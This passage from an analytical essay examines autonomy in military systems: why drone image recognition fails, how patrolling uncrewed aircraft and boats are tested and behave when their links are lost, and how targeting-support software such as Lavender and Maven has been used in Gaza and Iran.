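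Three months later, Zhluktenko said that the Hornet's operator chooses and locks the target, and that every system on the battlefield still had a person substantially involved. Both accounts could be correct if the Hornet can operate in either mode. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes another drone, the Bumblebee, as able to work with or without a pilot. Zhluktenko has experience of the fighting, and the Janes expert does not speak for the units involved, but neither account establishes how often a Hornet selects its own target.

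### Why image recognition fails

Few civilian objects could be mistaken for the radars that the Harpy attacks. A drone's camera, however, records everything in front of it, so the software has to distinguish targets from all other objects by appearance.

Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its internal values until it usually gives the correct label. In flight, the network scores how closely each object matches the classes it has learned, and a high enough score counts as a detection. Developers don't write explicit rules for what a tank looks like, so the network may rely partly on mud if most of the tanks in the training images stood in muddy fields.

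A tank's appearance can change much more between January and July than the signals from a given type of radar. Snow changes the background and hides the tank's outline, and camouflage nets break up its shape. A damaged tank may look unlike anything in the training images, so the software may miss it even if its gun still works. The software may also mistake a burnt-out wreck or an inflatable decoy for a working tank. Bondar lists decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, snow and darkness among the main obstacles to recognising targets. She also reports that AI can detect decoys that fool people, but developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its methods.

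No public field test appears to have measured how much less accurate these drones are in conditions their training did not cover. It is hard to estimate this from manufacturers' figures. For example, CSIS reports that ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module, locks on to targets from a kilometre away with a precision of about 90 centimetres. That figure describes where the drone hits, not how often the module would mistake a tractor for a tank in snow.

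The amount of training data is not a good substitute for such a test. The algorithm in the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that these would make only about nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and the people inside. The comparison is a little unfair, since carefully chosen stills can show far more variety than nine hours of continuous film. The Hornet's developers reportedly used thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. But unless the footage also included enough ambulances, tractors and delivery vans, the network could not have learned from it how civilian vehicles differ from its targets.

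Distance also makes targets harder to recognise. At 500 metres, an FPV camera with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view would capture a width of 1,000 metres. Each pixel would represent about 1.6 metres, so a seven-metre tank would be between four and five pixels long. That may be why the developer who called the technology raw said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 20-degree view would show the same tank about 38 pixels long at a kilometre, which could be enough to recognise it. But a person half a metre wide would be less than three pixels across, too few to show whether they were holding a rifle or raising their hands.

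At such distances the pilot may be unable to check what the software has found. A speaker quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) says with approval that AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who approves a square around something they can't see is relying on the software, much as the Patriot crew relied on a symbol.

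Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish civilian from military vehicles of the same make. A van carrying mortar bombs and a van delivering parcels may look identical from above. A soldier who watched them for an hour might see who loaded them, but a single image would not show this. ZIR's software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. This may help a pilot who knows which car the enemy is using. But the company says that its module can also find and attack targets within a zone without communication. If the target profile for such a mission included cars, every family car in the zone would match.

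Residents of Zaporizhzhia have tried to exploit these weaknesses by covering gas tanks with slanted plastic sheets, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur. It is unknown whether this works. If it does, Russian developers could add images of covered tanks to the training data.

Frequent retraining also makes a drone less predictable to its users, because it may respond differently to the same vehicle after an update. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has had time to review it fully. They also explain why errors in such a model matter more in an autonomous weapon. If a recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard who has to decide what to do can see on the video that the man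 has no weapon. If the same system controls a weapon beyond radio range, nobody can stop the attack. Its users may also be unable to set suitable limits beforehand, because they don't know which objects it will confuse.

### Whether the last stretch stays limited

Wood and colleagues consider "last mile" autonomy the most constrained form of AI in autonomous weapons. They include in this category weapons that make the final selection of a target within narrow limits set by people, and weapons that become autonomous only when they lose their link to the operator. In their view, the problems of such systems are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. Software that recommends targets raises more varied concerns, including how it may distort human judgement.

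This is persuasive when a pilot has locked onto a particular truck, because the pilot has delegated little to the machine and the attack will be over within a minute. It is less persuasive for the category as a whole, because Wood and colleagues also include the Harpy, which searches for its own targets. They say that weapons in this category do not search "vast unbounded areas", but a bounded area can still be too large for the weapon's user to know what is inside. Their short list of remaining problems also includes most of the reasons people worry about autonomous weapons.

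The opposing worry is that autonomy intended as a fallback for jamming will become the normal way to attack. Some evidence supports this. Operators already lose the signal often, and the Hornet may lose it just by diving. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also hopes that autonomy will let one person control many drones at once. If ten drones reached their targets in the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each, even with perfect links.

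The Fourth Law told CSIS that last-stretch guidance is the first of five steps towards full autonomy. Later steps include automatic target selection and navigation without GPS, so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Bondar thinks other Ukrainian companies are following a broadly similar path. The five steps are a manufacturer's ambitions, and the army may not use every function it can buy.

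Pilots can keep control despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The cable lets them watch and steer until impact. Both armies turned to these drones partly because image-guided drones were not ready. An expert interviewed by UNN expects Ukrainian forces to still need operators in the medium term, because an error during a long independent flight could turn a drone against friendly troops or civilians.

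The pilot's control depends largely on what the software is allowed to do when it loses the original target. If it may attack only the object the pilot marked, the pilot's choice still limits the attack, even if the link fails. If it may look for a substitute, every lost link turns a piloted drone into one that searches for its own targets, and the operator cannot know beforehand which attacks will end that way.

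## Armed aircraft and boats on long patrols

An attack drone in Ukraine usually makes one flight and one attack. The US armed forces are now buying uncrewed aircraft and boats that can carry weapons, patrol for hours or weeks, and return. Such platforms were hypothetical when Horowitz wrote about them in 2016. One patrol can require many kinds of judgement, whereas a mine requires only one and a Patriot battery a few.

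The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that Anduril and General Atomics won the first production contracts in June 2026, for the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A. The Air Force wants 500 CCAs ready for combat by 2032 and a total fleet of 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

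In September 2026, the US Navy announced contracts for 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, 2026). An older prototype, the 42-metre Seahawk, has since sailed with an aircraft carrier and its escorts. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the Seahawk as designed to operate for months.

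### The judgements in one patrol

The crew of an armed aircraft or boat must choose a route, decide how to use their sensors, identify what they detect, rank possible targets, pick a weapon and know when to break off. Software can take over some of these judgements but not others. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that ranking vehicles by "levels of autonomy" does not help designers, partly because the way people and computers divide the work may change between phases of a mission.

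| Judgement | What software does today | What people still do, or what is only planned |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Steers boats around obstacles and restricted areas, and turns a pilot's broad orders into an aircraft's manoeuvres | People set the mission |
| Use of sensors | Has carried out surveillance from a boat in an exercise | People decide what to look for |
| Identification | Public accounts do not establish how much it does | A person has to be satisfied before a CCA fires |
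| Priority among targets | Has performed simulated combat tasks under a pilot's orders | People rank real targets; the Navy wants swarms that need no human command |
| Choice of weapon | Runs the firing sequence after a person decides to fire | A person decides whether to release a weapon |
| When to break off | Can return to base if communications fail | A person decides whether to call off an attack |

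Navigation is the most automated of these. Leidos, which built the Seahawk and its sister vessel Sea Hunter, says that Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles by itself from Hawaii to San Diego in 2026 (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight, and the YFQ-44A's software determined how to carry them out.

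The Air Force reserves the decision to fire for people. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A, one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), fired an unarmed AIM-120 AMRAAM missile at a virtual target. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force promises that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". Under that rule, a CCA spends almost no time acting as an autonomous weapon, even on a long patrol.

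But General Dale White, who oversees the program, adds in the same statement that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The statement does not specify those parameters. The two remarks are compatible if the pilot names a particular aircraft and the software handles the rest. If the pilot instead sets an area and a class of target, the software would choose the target, and the pilot would know little more about it than the user of a searching Harpy does.

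It is less clear what the Navy's larger boats will be allowed to do. The Seahawk carried no weapons when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the Navy has not disclosed what it carries now, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there." Another uncrewed vessel, the Ranger, test-fired a missile in 2021. People can operate such craft remotely, semi-autonomously or, with suitable technology, autonomously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*. Knowing that a vessel carries a missile is therefore not enough to tell who would decide to fire it.

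Smaller boats have already been used in combat. In June 2026 a Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by Saronic, rescued two American helicopter pilots off Oman. On 12 July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) describes the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat. The attacking boats were on one-way missions, so the same type of boat served as a platform in June and as a munition in July. Which of Horowitz's levels applies therefore depends on the boat's mission as well as its design.

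The software also had to do little to distinguish targets in the attack, because a naval base does not move and planners can choose it beforehand. It is not publicly known whether people steered the Corsairs. In an exercise five days later, a Navy unit drove an explosive boat into an old assault ship (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*, 2026). Neither the attack nor the exercise tested whether a boat can pick out an enemy vessel among fishing boats.

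### Failures in trials

In July 2025 an uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, also describes an accident a few weeks earlier. An uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

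A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined in both accidents. Onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software companies. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes, so the explanation comes only from an anonymous source.

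A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring nobody. General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The company's president said in an interview that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this aircraft (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). By December the YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

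These accidents were failures of navigation, flight control and command links. None of the craft was identifying or attacking targets, so the accidents are not evidence about discrimination. They do show one risk of a broad task. A patrol craft needs separate programs for steering, sensing and planning, often from different companies, and each can work in its own tests but fail when it has to exchange commands with the others.

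Navigation errors are also easier to notice than targeting errors. A collision leaves two damaged boats, but when software labels a trawler as a warship in an unarmed trial, the only trace is a log entry, which someone who knows what the vessel was has to check.

### Why a broad task is expensive to test

Suppose testers want to show that recognition software is wrong about fewer than one object in 1,000. In each trial, they present it with an object whose identity they know. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. After 2,995 trials without an error, the testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

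A single error would raise the number of trials required to about 4,740. Even software that is much better than it needs to be could make one. If its true error rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one error in 2,995 trials.

The result applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the platform must recognise five types of target in four kinds of weather, over five kinds of terrain and against three kinds of countermeasure, such as nets, smoke and decoys. That makes 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations. If success in one gave no information about the others, testers would need 300 × 2,995 = 898,500 trials without an error. At one trial an hour, day and night, the trials would take more than a century.

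Each additional kind of variation multiplies the number of combinations. Distinguishing day from night would double it to 600. A weapon that responds to one radar signal avoids most of this variation, because the signal changes little between snow and sand. Longer patrols mostly expose a platform to the same conditions more often, although a patrol that lasts into another season or reaches another coast adds new conditions.

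The calculation also assumes that testers know the right answer. They can check whether a vehicle was a tank, but experienced officers may disagree about which of two enemy boats the software should have attacked first, or whether it should have broken off ten minutes earlier.

The same arithmetic applies to safety records. Leidos says that its vessels and software have logged more than 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation. If "safe" means without a serious accident, 14,000 hours would show with 95 per cent confidence that such accidents happen less than once every 4,700 hours or so. The chance of one during a 30-day patrol could still be as high as 14 per cent. The record also spans more than a decade, during which the software presumably changed, and it covers seamanship rather than targeting.

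### Carry-over, simulation and software updates

Results from one combination usually carry over to others to some extent. If snow makes every target harder to recognise by about the same amount, testers don't need to try every target in snow over every terrain. The table assumes that the trials are spread evenly over the 300 combinations and that no errors occur. Its last column gives the chance of missing a fault that affects only one combination and causes an error there one time in 100.

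| Total trials | Trials per combination | Where the average error rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Chance of overlooking the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | About 10 | Over all combinations together | 90% |
| 14,975 | About 50 | For each target type, weather, terrain or countermeasure taken singly | 61% |
| 74,875 | About 250 | For each pair, such as one target type in snow | 8% |
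| 898,500 | 2,995 | For each combination | Practically none |

An army does not meet the 300 combinations in equal numbers. If it spends the winter in a snowy forest where the enemy uses nets, that one combination may account for most of its encounters. A fault in that combination could then affect most of the army's encounters, even though it adds so little to the average across all 300 that a fleet manager might accept the 2,995 trials. The table also assumes that each trial is independent, and a thousand images of the same tank on the same morning are not.

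Simulation can supply many trials cheaply. The Air Force uses live flights partly to check its simulations. General White said that the July shot let it validate digital models "with actual data". A shot at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the aircraft properly and that the data link works, but it can't show how the software would respond to an unexpected airliner unless somebody has put one into the simulation.

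If a simulator leaves out the glare of low sun on wet metal, a million simulated trials would give no information about the errors that glare causes. To show that everything the simulator omits causes fewer than one error in 1,000 trials, testers would again need 2,995 error-free trials in the real world, under the conditions they expect in use.

Simulation is more useful for finding the weak points. If simulation and some live checks showed that 270 of the combinations were no harder than the worst 30, testers could concentrate on those 30. They would then need 89,850 live trials, a tenth of the original total but still a great many for aircraft.

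Exercises add realism. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. But flights in one exercise share much of the same weather, terrain and opposition, so they cover few combinations of these conditions. Short demonstrations cover even fewer. In 2026, HD Hyundai and Anduril ran an uncrewed vessel off California for about three and a half hours while shore stations watched. The vessel navigated, changed missions and responded to system failures (The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026)), but the demonstration did not show how often these functions would fail in a month.

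Software updates can make test results out of date. At 100 trials a day, a series of 2,995 takes 30 days. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may replace a recognition model within weeks. A new version could therefore arrive before testers finish testing one combination.

After a software update, how much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on what changed. Correcting an autopilot's weight calculation should not affect target recognition if the two programs are properly separate, but retraining a neural network on images of snow may also change how it responds to sand. Testers can check for this by running old sensor recordings through the new version, but the recordings do not show how the platform would have moved or aimed its sensors under the new software.

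The Air Force also wants to move software between aircraft. Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, a blog post reproducing an account of these tests, quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich as saying that a common architecture lets the "best algorithms" reach any compliant aircraft rapidly. That would speed up corrections. But an algorithm tested with one aircraft's sensors may perform differently with another's, so at least some of the trials would need repeating on each type of aircraft.

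### Whether more time to look improves discrimination

Breadth and long patrols can create problems, but they may also help. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, which leaves more time to observe and be sure before using force. He thinks this can further reduce misidentification.

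A reusable platform has advantages over a munition. It can circle a truck to see it from the other side and compare a camera image with a radar return. It might watch the truck for an hour to see whether soldiers or farmers unload it. If the truck's identity is still unclear, the platform can return to base with its missile. There is less reason to hold back a munition that will be lost if it doesn't strike, which led to the "go for broke" tactic in Kish's model.

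A platform with several weapons can also match the weapon to the surroundings. When Deptula commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi troops placed air-defence weapons near legally protected sites. He had his aircraft attack the weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. A Harpy that finds a radar on a school roof has only its own warhead. But people chose the weapon in Iraq, and software could make that choice only if it had data showing that the building was a school.

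Deptula offers no trial results, and his argument holds only if additional looks can correct the first mistake. Suppose a munition passes five bulldozers before it attacks anything, and its software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each for a tank. The average number of mistaken identifications is then 0.05. An aircraft on a longer patrol passes 50 bulldozers but requires two looks to agree. If the errors are independent, each bulldozer has a 0.01 per cent chance of being mistaken for a tank both times, and the average falls to 0.005, a tenth of the munition's figure.

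Suppose instead that one bulldozer in 500 has an attachment that makes the software misidentify it from every angle. The aircraft will then make an average of 0.1 mistaken identifications among the 50 bulldozers, twice the munition's figure, however many times it looks at each one. A different sensor or a person might correct the error.

The platform also needs enough time and safety to wait. A boat watching a slow vessel in open water may have hours. A CCA facing an enemy fighter does not, because the fighter can shoot first. This second case is relevant because both CCAs that have fired missiles fired air-to-air missiles. Deptula counts a shorter interval between finding and attacking a target as a major advantage. A force can wait in one attack and act quickly in another, but it can't gain both advantages in the same attack. If the platform is about to be shot down, its missile will be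 lost with it, so there is again pressure to fire.

The software must also be allowed to leave without attacking, and the relevant facts must be visible. An aircraft that watches a truck for an hour may show who uses it, but it cannot show who is inside a closed building, however long it circles.

Even when all this is true, the benefit comes from staying longer, and a remotely piloted drone can stay just as long while a person watches the video. Deptula's argument supports using a long-endurance platform instead of a munition more clearly than it supports using software instead of a remote pilot. There is a better case for software than for a remote pilot when one person would have to watch too many screens, or when the link to the pilot has failed.

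Deptula expected in that essay that CCAs would use autonomous means to "control, assess, and employ weapons". The Air Force later promised that a person would decide every weapon release, which gives the aircraft less autonomy than he expected. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of longer observation, as long as the operator uses the time to look and doesn't simply accept the software's label, as the Patriot crew did.

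### When communications fail

People can recall a patrolling aircraft or boat, unlike a mine, but only if the message reaches it. If the craft loses contact, it does what its designers or users chose in advance. It may return, stop, continue without permission to fire, or continue with that permission.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after lost communications as a proven capability. For an aircraft a few hundred kilometres from base, this can end the danger within about an hour. A boat may be much farther away. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, has pointed to the difficulty of using uncrewed systems across "5,000nmi of Pacific". Leidos's totals of more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours imply an average speed of about 14 knots. At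 that speed, a boat would take about 15 days to travel 5,000 nautical miles.

If such a boat kept its permission to attack on the way, nobody could withdraw that permission for two weeks unless contact returned. By Scharre's measure of operational risk, the boat could therefore do more damage than a Patriot battery before anyone stopped it, even if it fired much more slowly.

A craft that stops where it is avoids the voyage but is easy to find or capture. In September 2026 an American underwater survey drone, a Dive-LD, broke down near the Strait of Hormuz and was "essentially dead in the water for more than a day", according to a US spokesman. Iran then took it. *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the spokesman did not explain the fault, so lost communications may not have been involved. Even so, losing a stationary craft gives a navy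 a reason to want others to keep moving.

If a boat's default response to losing contact is to go home, an enemy can remove it from the battle by jamming it. Commanders may then prefer a boat that continues its mission, just as both armies in Ukraine wanted drones that could finish an attack after jamming. If the boat also has permission to fire while out of contact, jamming changes it from a supervised platform into an autonomous weapon.

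A boat can be designed to keep navigating and observing when it loses contact, but not to fire until contact returns. Its user keeps control over every attack but loses some military value, since the boat cannot attack while the enemy is jamming it. Backup links reduce this loss. Leidos says that the Seahawk can switch to other communications paths if its main link fails, and that it has reached its waypoints without GPS. Backup links help less if the same jamming or damage disables them all.

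The Air Force promises that a person will keep command and control of each CCA "at all times", but it cannot guarantee this in a war against an enemy that can jam or destroy the aircraft's communication links. It can only decide beforehand whether the aircraft may fire when those links are lost. Its published account of the July test does not cover that situation.

An enemy can also break the chain of command without breaking the radio link. If an enemy sinks the ship that controls a group of boats, their satellite connection may still work, but nobody is giving them orders until another ship takes over. A boat that checks only for a signal could keep following its last instructions. To detect the loss of command, it would have to check regularly for a fresh instruction from a person with authority over it.

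## Target lists for a whole war: Lavender and Maven

The US Air Force has promised that a person will decide every weapon release by its new uncrewed jets. In Gaza and Iran, officers have already approved thousands of attacks on targets that software helped to find, propose or process. The software combines data from a whole theatre of war but carries no weapons, so people order aircraft or missiles to attack. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and the American Maven Smart System, which handles many kinds of target.

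### From data to an approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System for it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system can combine drone video, radar images, signals intelligence and documents on one map.

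Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes models that look for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images. Maven shows their detections to the whole staff in real time. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, and another algorithm uses factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the weapons that could attack it. Once the chain of command approves, the user orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

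Armed forces want this help because they collect far more images than people can examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Software therefore has to do some of the first sorting, and this affects what analysts look at. They can reject a bad proposal, but they may never see a hospital that the software failed to mark.

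Maven also uses a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS describes more limited uses, such as answering analysts' questions, finding patterns among thousands of detections and helping to develop courses of action. Neither account establishes how much commanders rely on Claude's rankings.

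Software that looks for people uses a different kind of target profile. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), such software may flag someone whose pattern of life correlates with that of suspected targets. This profile is statistical, so a militant's brother or landlord might also fit it.

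According to The Conversation, Israel reportedly links three programs. Lavender identifies people, Habsora identifies buildings, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a person Lavender has marked returns home. Blanchard and Bruun say the last program reportedly uses mobile phone locations.

### Why these are decision-support systems

Lavender and Maven give information to people who then decide whether to attack, so they are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) expressly excludes such tools from its scope.

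Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by what happens after an error. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. The systems also operate at different stages. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets during a mission, while a decision-support system can help to build the target list beforehand, choose the weapon and assess the damage afterwards.

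Decision support also raises a different legal problem, which is how far a person may rely on the software's output when making the legal judgement. That person makes the judgement after the software has produced its output, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it in advance.

### What is known about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 with its sister outlet Local Call, is the main public account of the program. According to Progressive Hub, which reproduces part of it, the sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that during the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

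Longreads (2024) quotes a passage reporting that officers had sweeping permission to adopt the lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Nover reports in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the program was known to have a 10 per cent error rate.

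The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

The two accounts conflict more about practice than about formal procedure, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds still authorises the attack. The magazine's account is somewhat credible because it draws on six people with direct experience, but they are anonymous, so outsiders cannot question them. The 20-second figure is less reliable than the rest because it is one officer's estimate of his or her own practice.

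At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Forty officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in under four weeks, so the length of the list alone did not make such quick approvals necessary. But a proper examination of the raw intelligence might take hours per person, and an army that insisted on it would have had to attack more slowly or shorten the list.

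### What a 10 per cent error rate does and does not show

If the 10 per cent error rate is the share of marked people who were not militants, the software wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The rate cannot be the share of all civilians who were marked, because a tenth of Gaza's population of more than two million is over 200,000 people, far more than the 37,000 marked.

Software that produced this many errors could still look very accurate if measured by the share of non-militants it classified correctly. If it assessed a million non-militants and wrongly marked 3,700 of them, that share would be about 99.6 per cent. As with Patriot in 2003, a low error rate per innocent person or aircraft can produce many errors when the system assesses a large number of them.

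The number of people attacked by mistake could be very different from 3,700, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and may not have chosen people from it at random. If it considered 5,000 of the marked people, with the same 10 per cent error rate, it would attack 500 by mistake if reviewers caught none of the errors and 250 if they caught half. If it began with the best-documented suspects, and only 2 per cent of those 5,000 were wrongly marked, it would attack 100 by mistake even without any review. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which of these figures is closest to the truth.

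Checking that the target is male would catch any woman the software had marked by mistake, but none of the wrongly marked men. How much the check helped would therefore depend on how many of the 3,700 were women.

The error rate also doesn't count harm to other people in the building. If Lavender correctly identified a militant, that would not count as an error even if the bomb also killed his children. Fortune (2024) reports, from the +972 account, that the army decided that as many as 15 or 20 other deaths would be acceptable for each junior Hamas member, and that it tended to bomb targets at home. Some of the systems often gave inaccurate estimates of how many other people were there.

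The reported figure of 15 or 20 bystanders per attack was a limit, not an average. A thousand attacks that each killed 15 bystanders would have killed 15,000 people, about as many as all the Palestinians who died in the first six weeks. But even with a much lower average, the bystanders killed could outnumber the mistaken targets. In the example of 5,000 attacks and 500 mistaken targets, an average of two bystanders per attack would mean 10,000 bystander deaths. Perfect identification would prevent the 500 mistaken attacks and the deaths around them, but the other 4,500 attacks would still kill about 9,000 bystanders.

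The criteria for the list matter as much as the software's accuracy. According to +972, Lavender's task included marking low-ranking members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If commanders had limited the task to senior members, the list would presumably have been much shorter with the same algorithm and data.

### How much faster Maven makes targeting

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the best-known figures on Maven's speed. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting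 both targets chosen and targets dismissed.

If a cell of 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If three people had to look at each target, each would have 24 seconds, which is close to the reported time for Lavender. However, the Army described the 1,000 decisions as a goal, not as something it had achieved.

Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the program and watched one exercise. This is reasonable evidence that Maven saves labour, but the comparison doesn't measure how many wrong targets each cell approved. In an exercise, somebody also knows what the practice targets are, and no families live beside them.

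The available figures on Maven's accuracy are old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. CSIS reports that the system has since improved dramatically and thinks it can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but gives no newer error rates to support this.

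Correctly identifying an object may also not be enough to prevent a mistaken attack. In 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the vehicle carried three men on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review. If his account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat.

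Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased afterwards. Information about which strikes used the software remains classified, so the increase could have had other causes. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian deaths.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about ten times as many as was possible before Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

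"Supported" could mean that the software found a missile launcher in a satellite image, proposed an attack on it, or only matched an aircraft to coordinates that people had chosen years before. Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of AI, each with its own problems. The public figures for Iran combine the two, so they don't show how many of the 13,500 targets people would have missed without the software.

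On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Military Times reports that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

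In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the base was probably a deliberate target, from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so on this account people had made the mistake long before the war.

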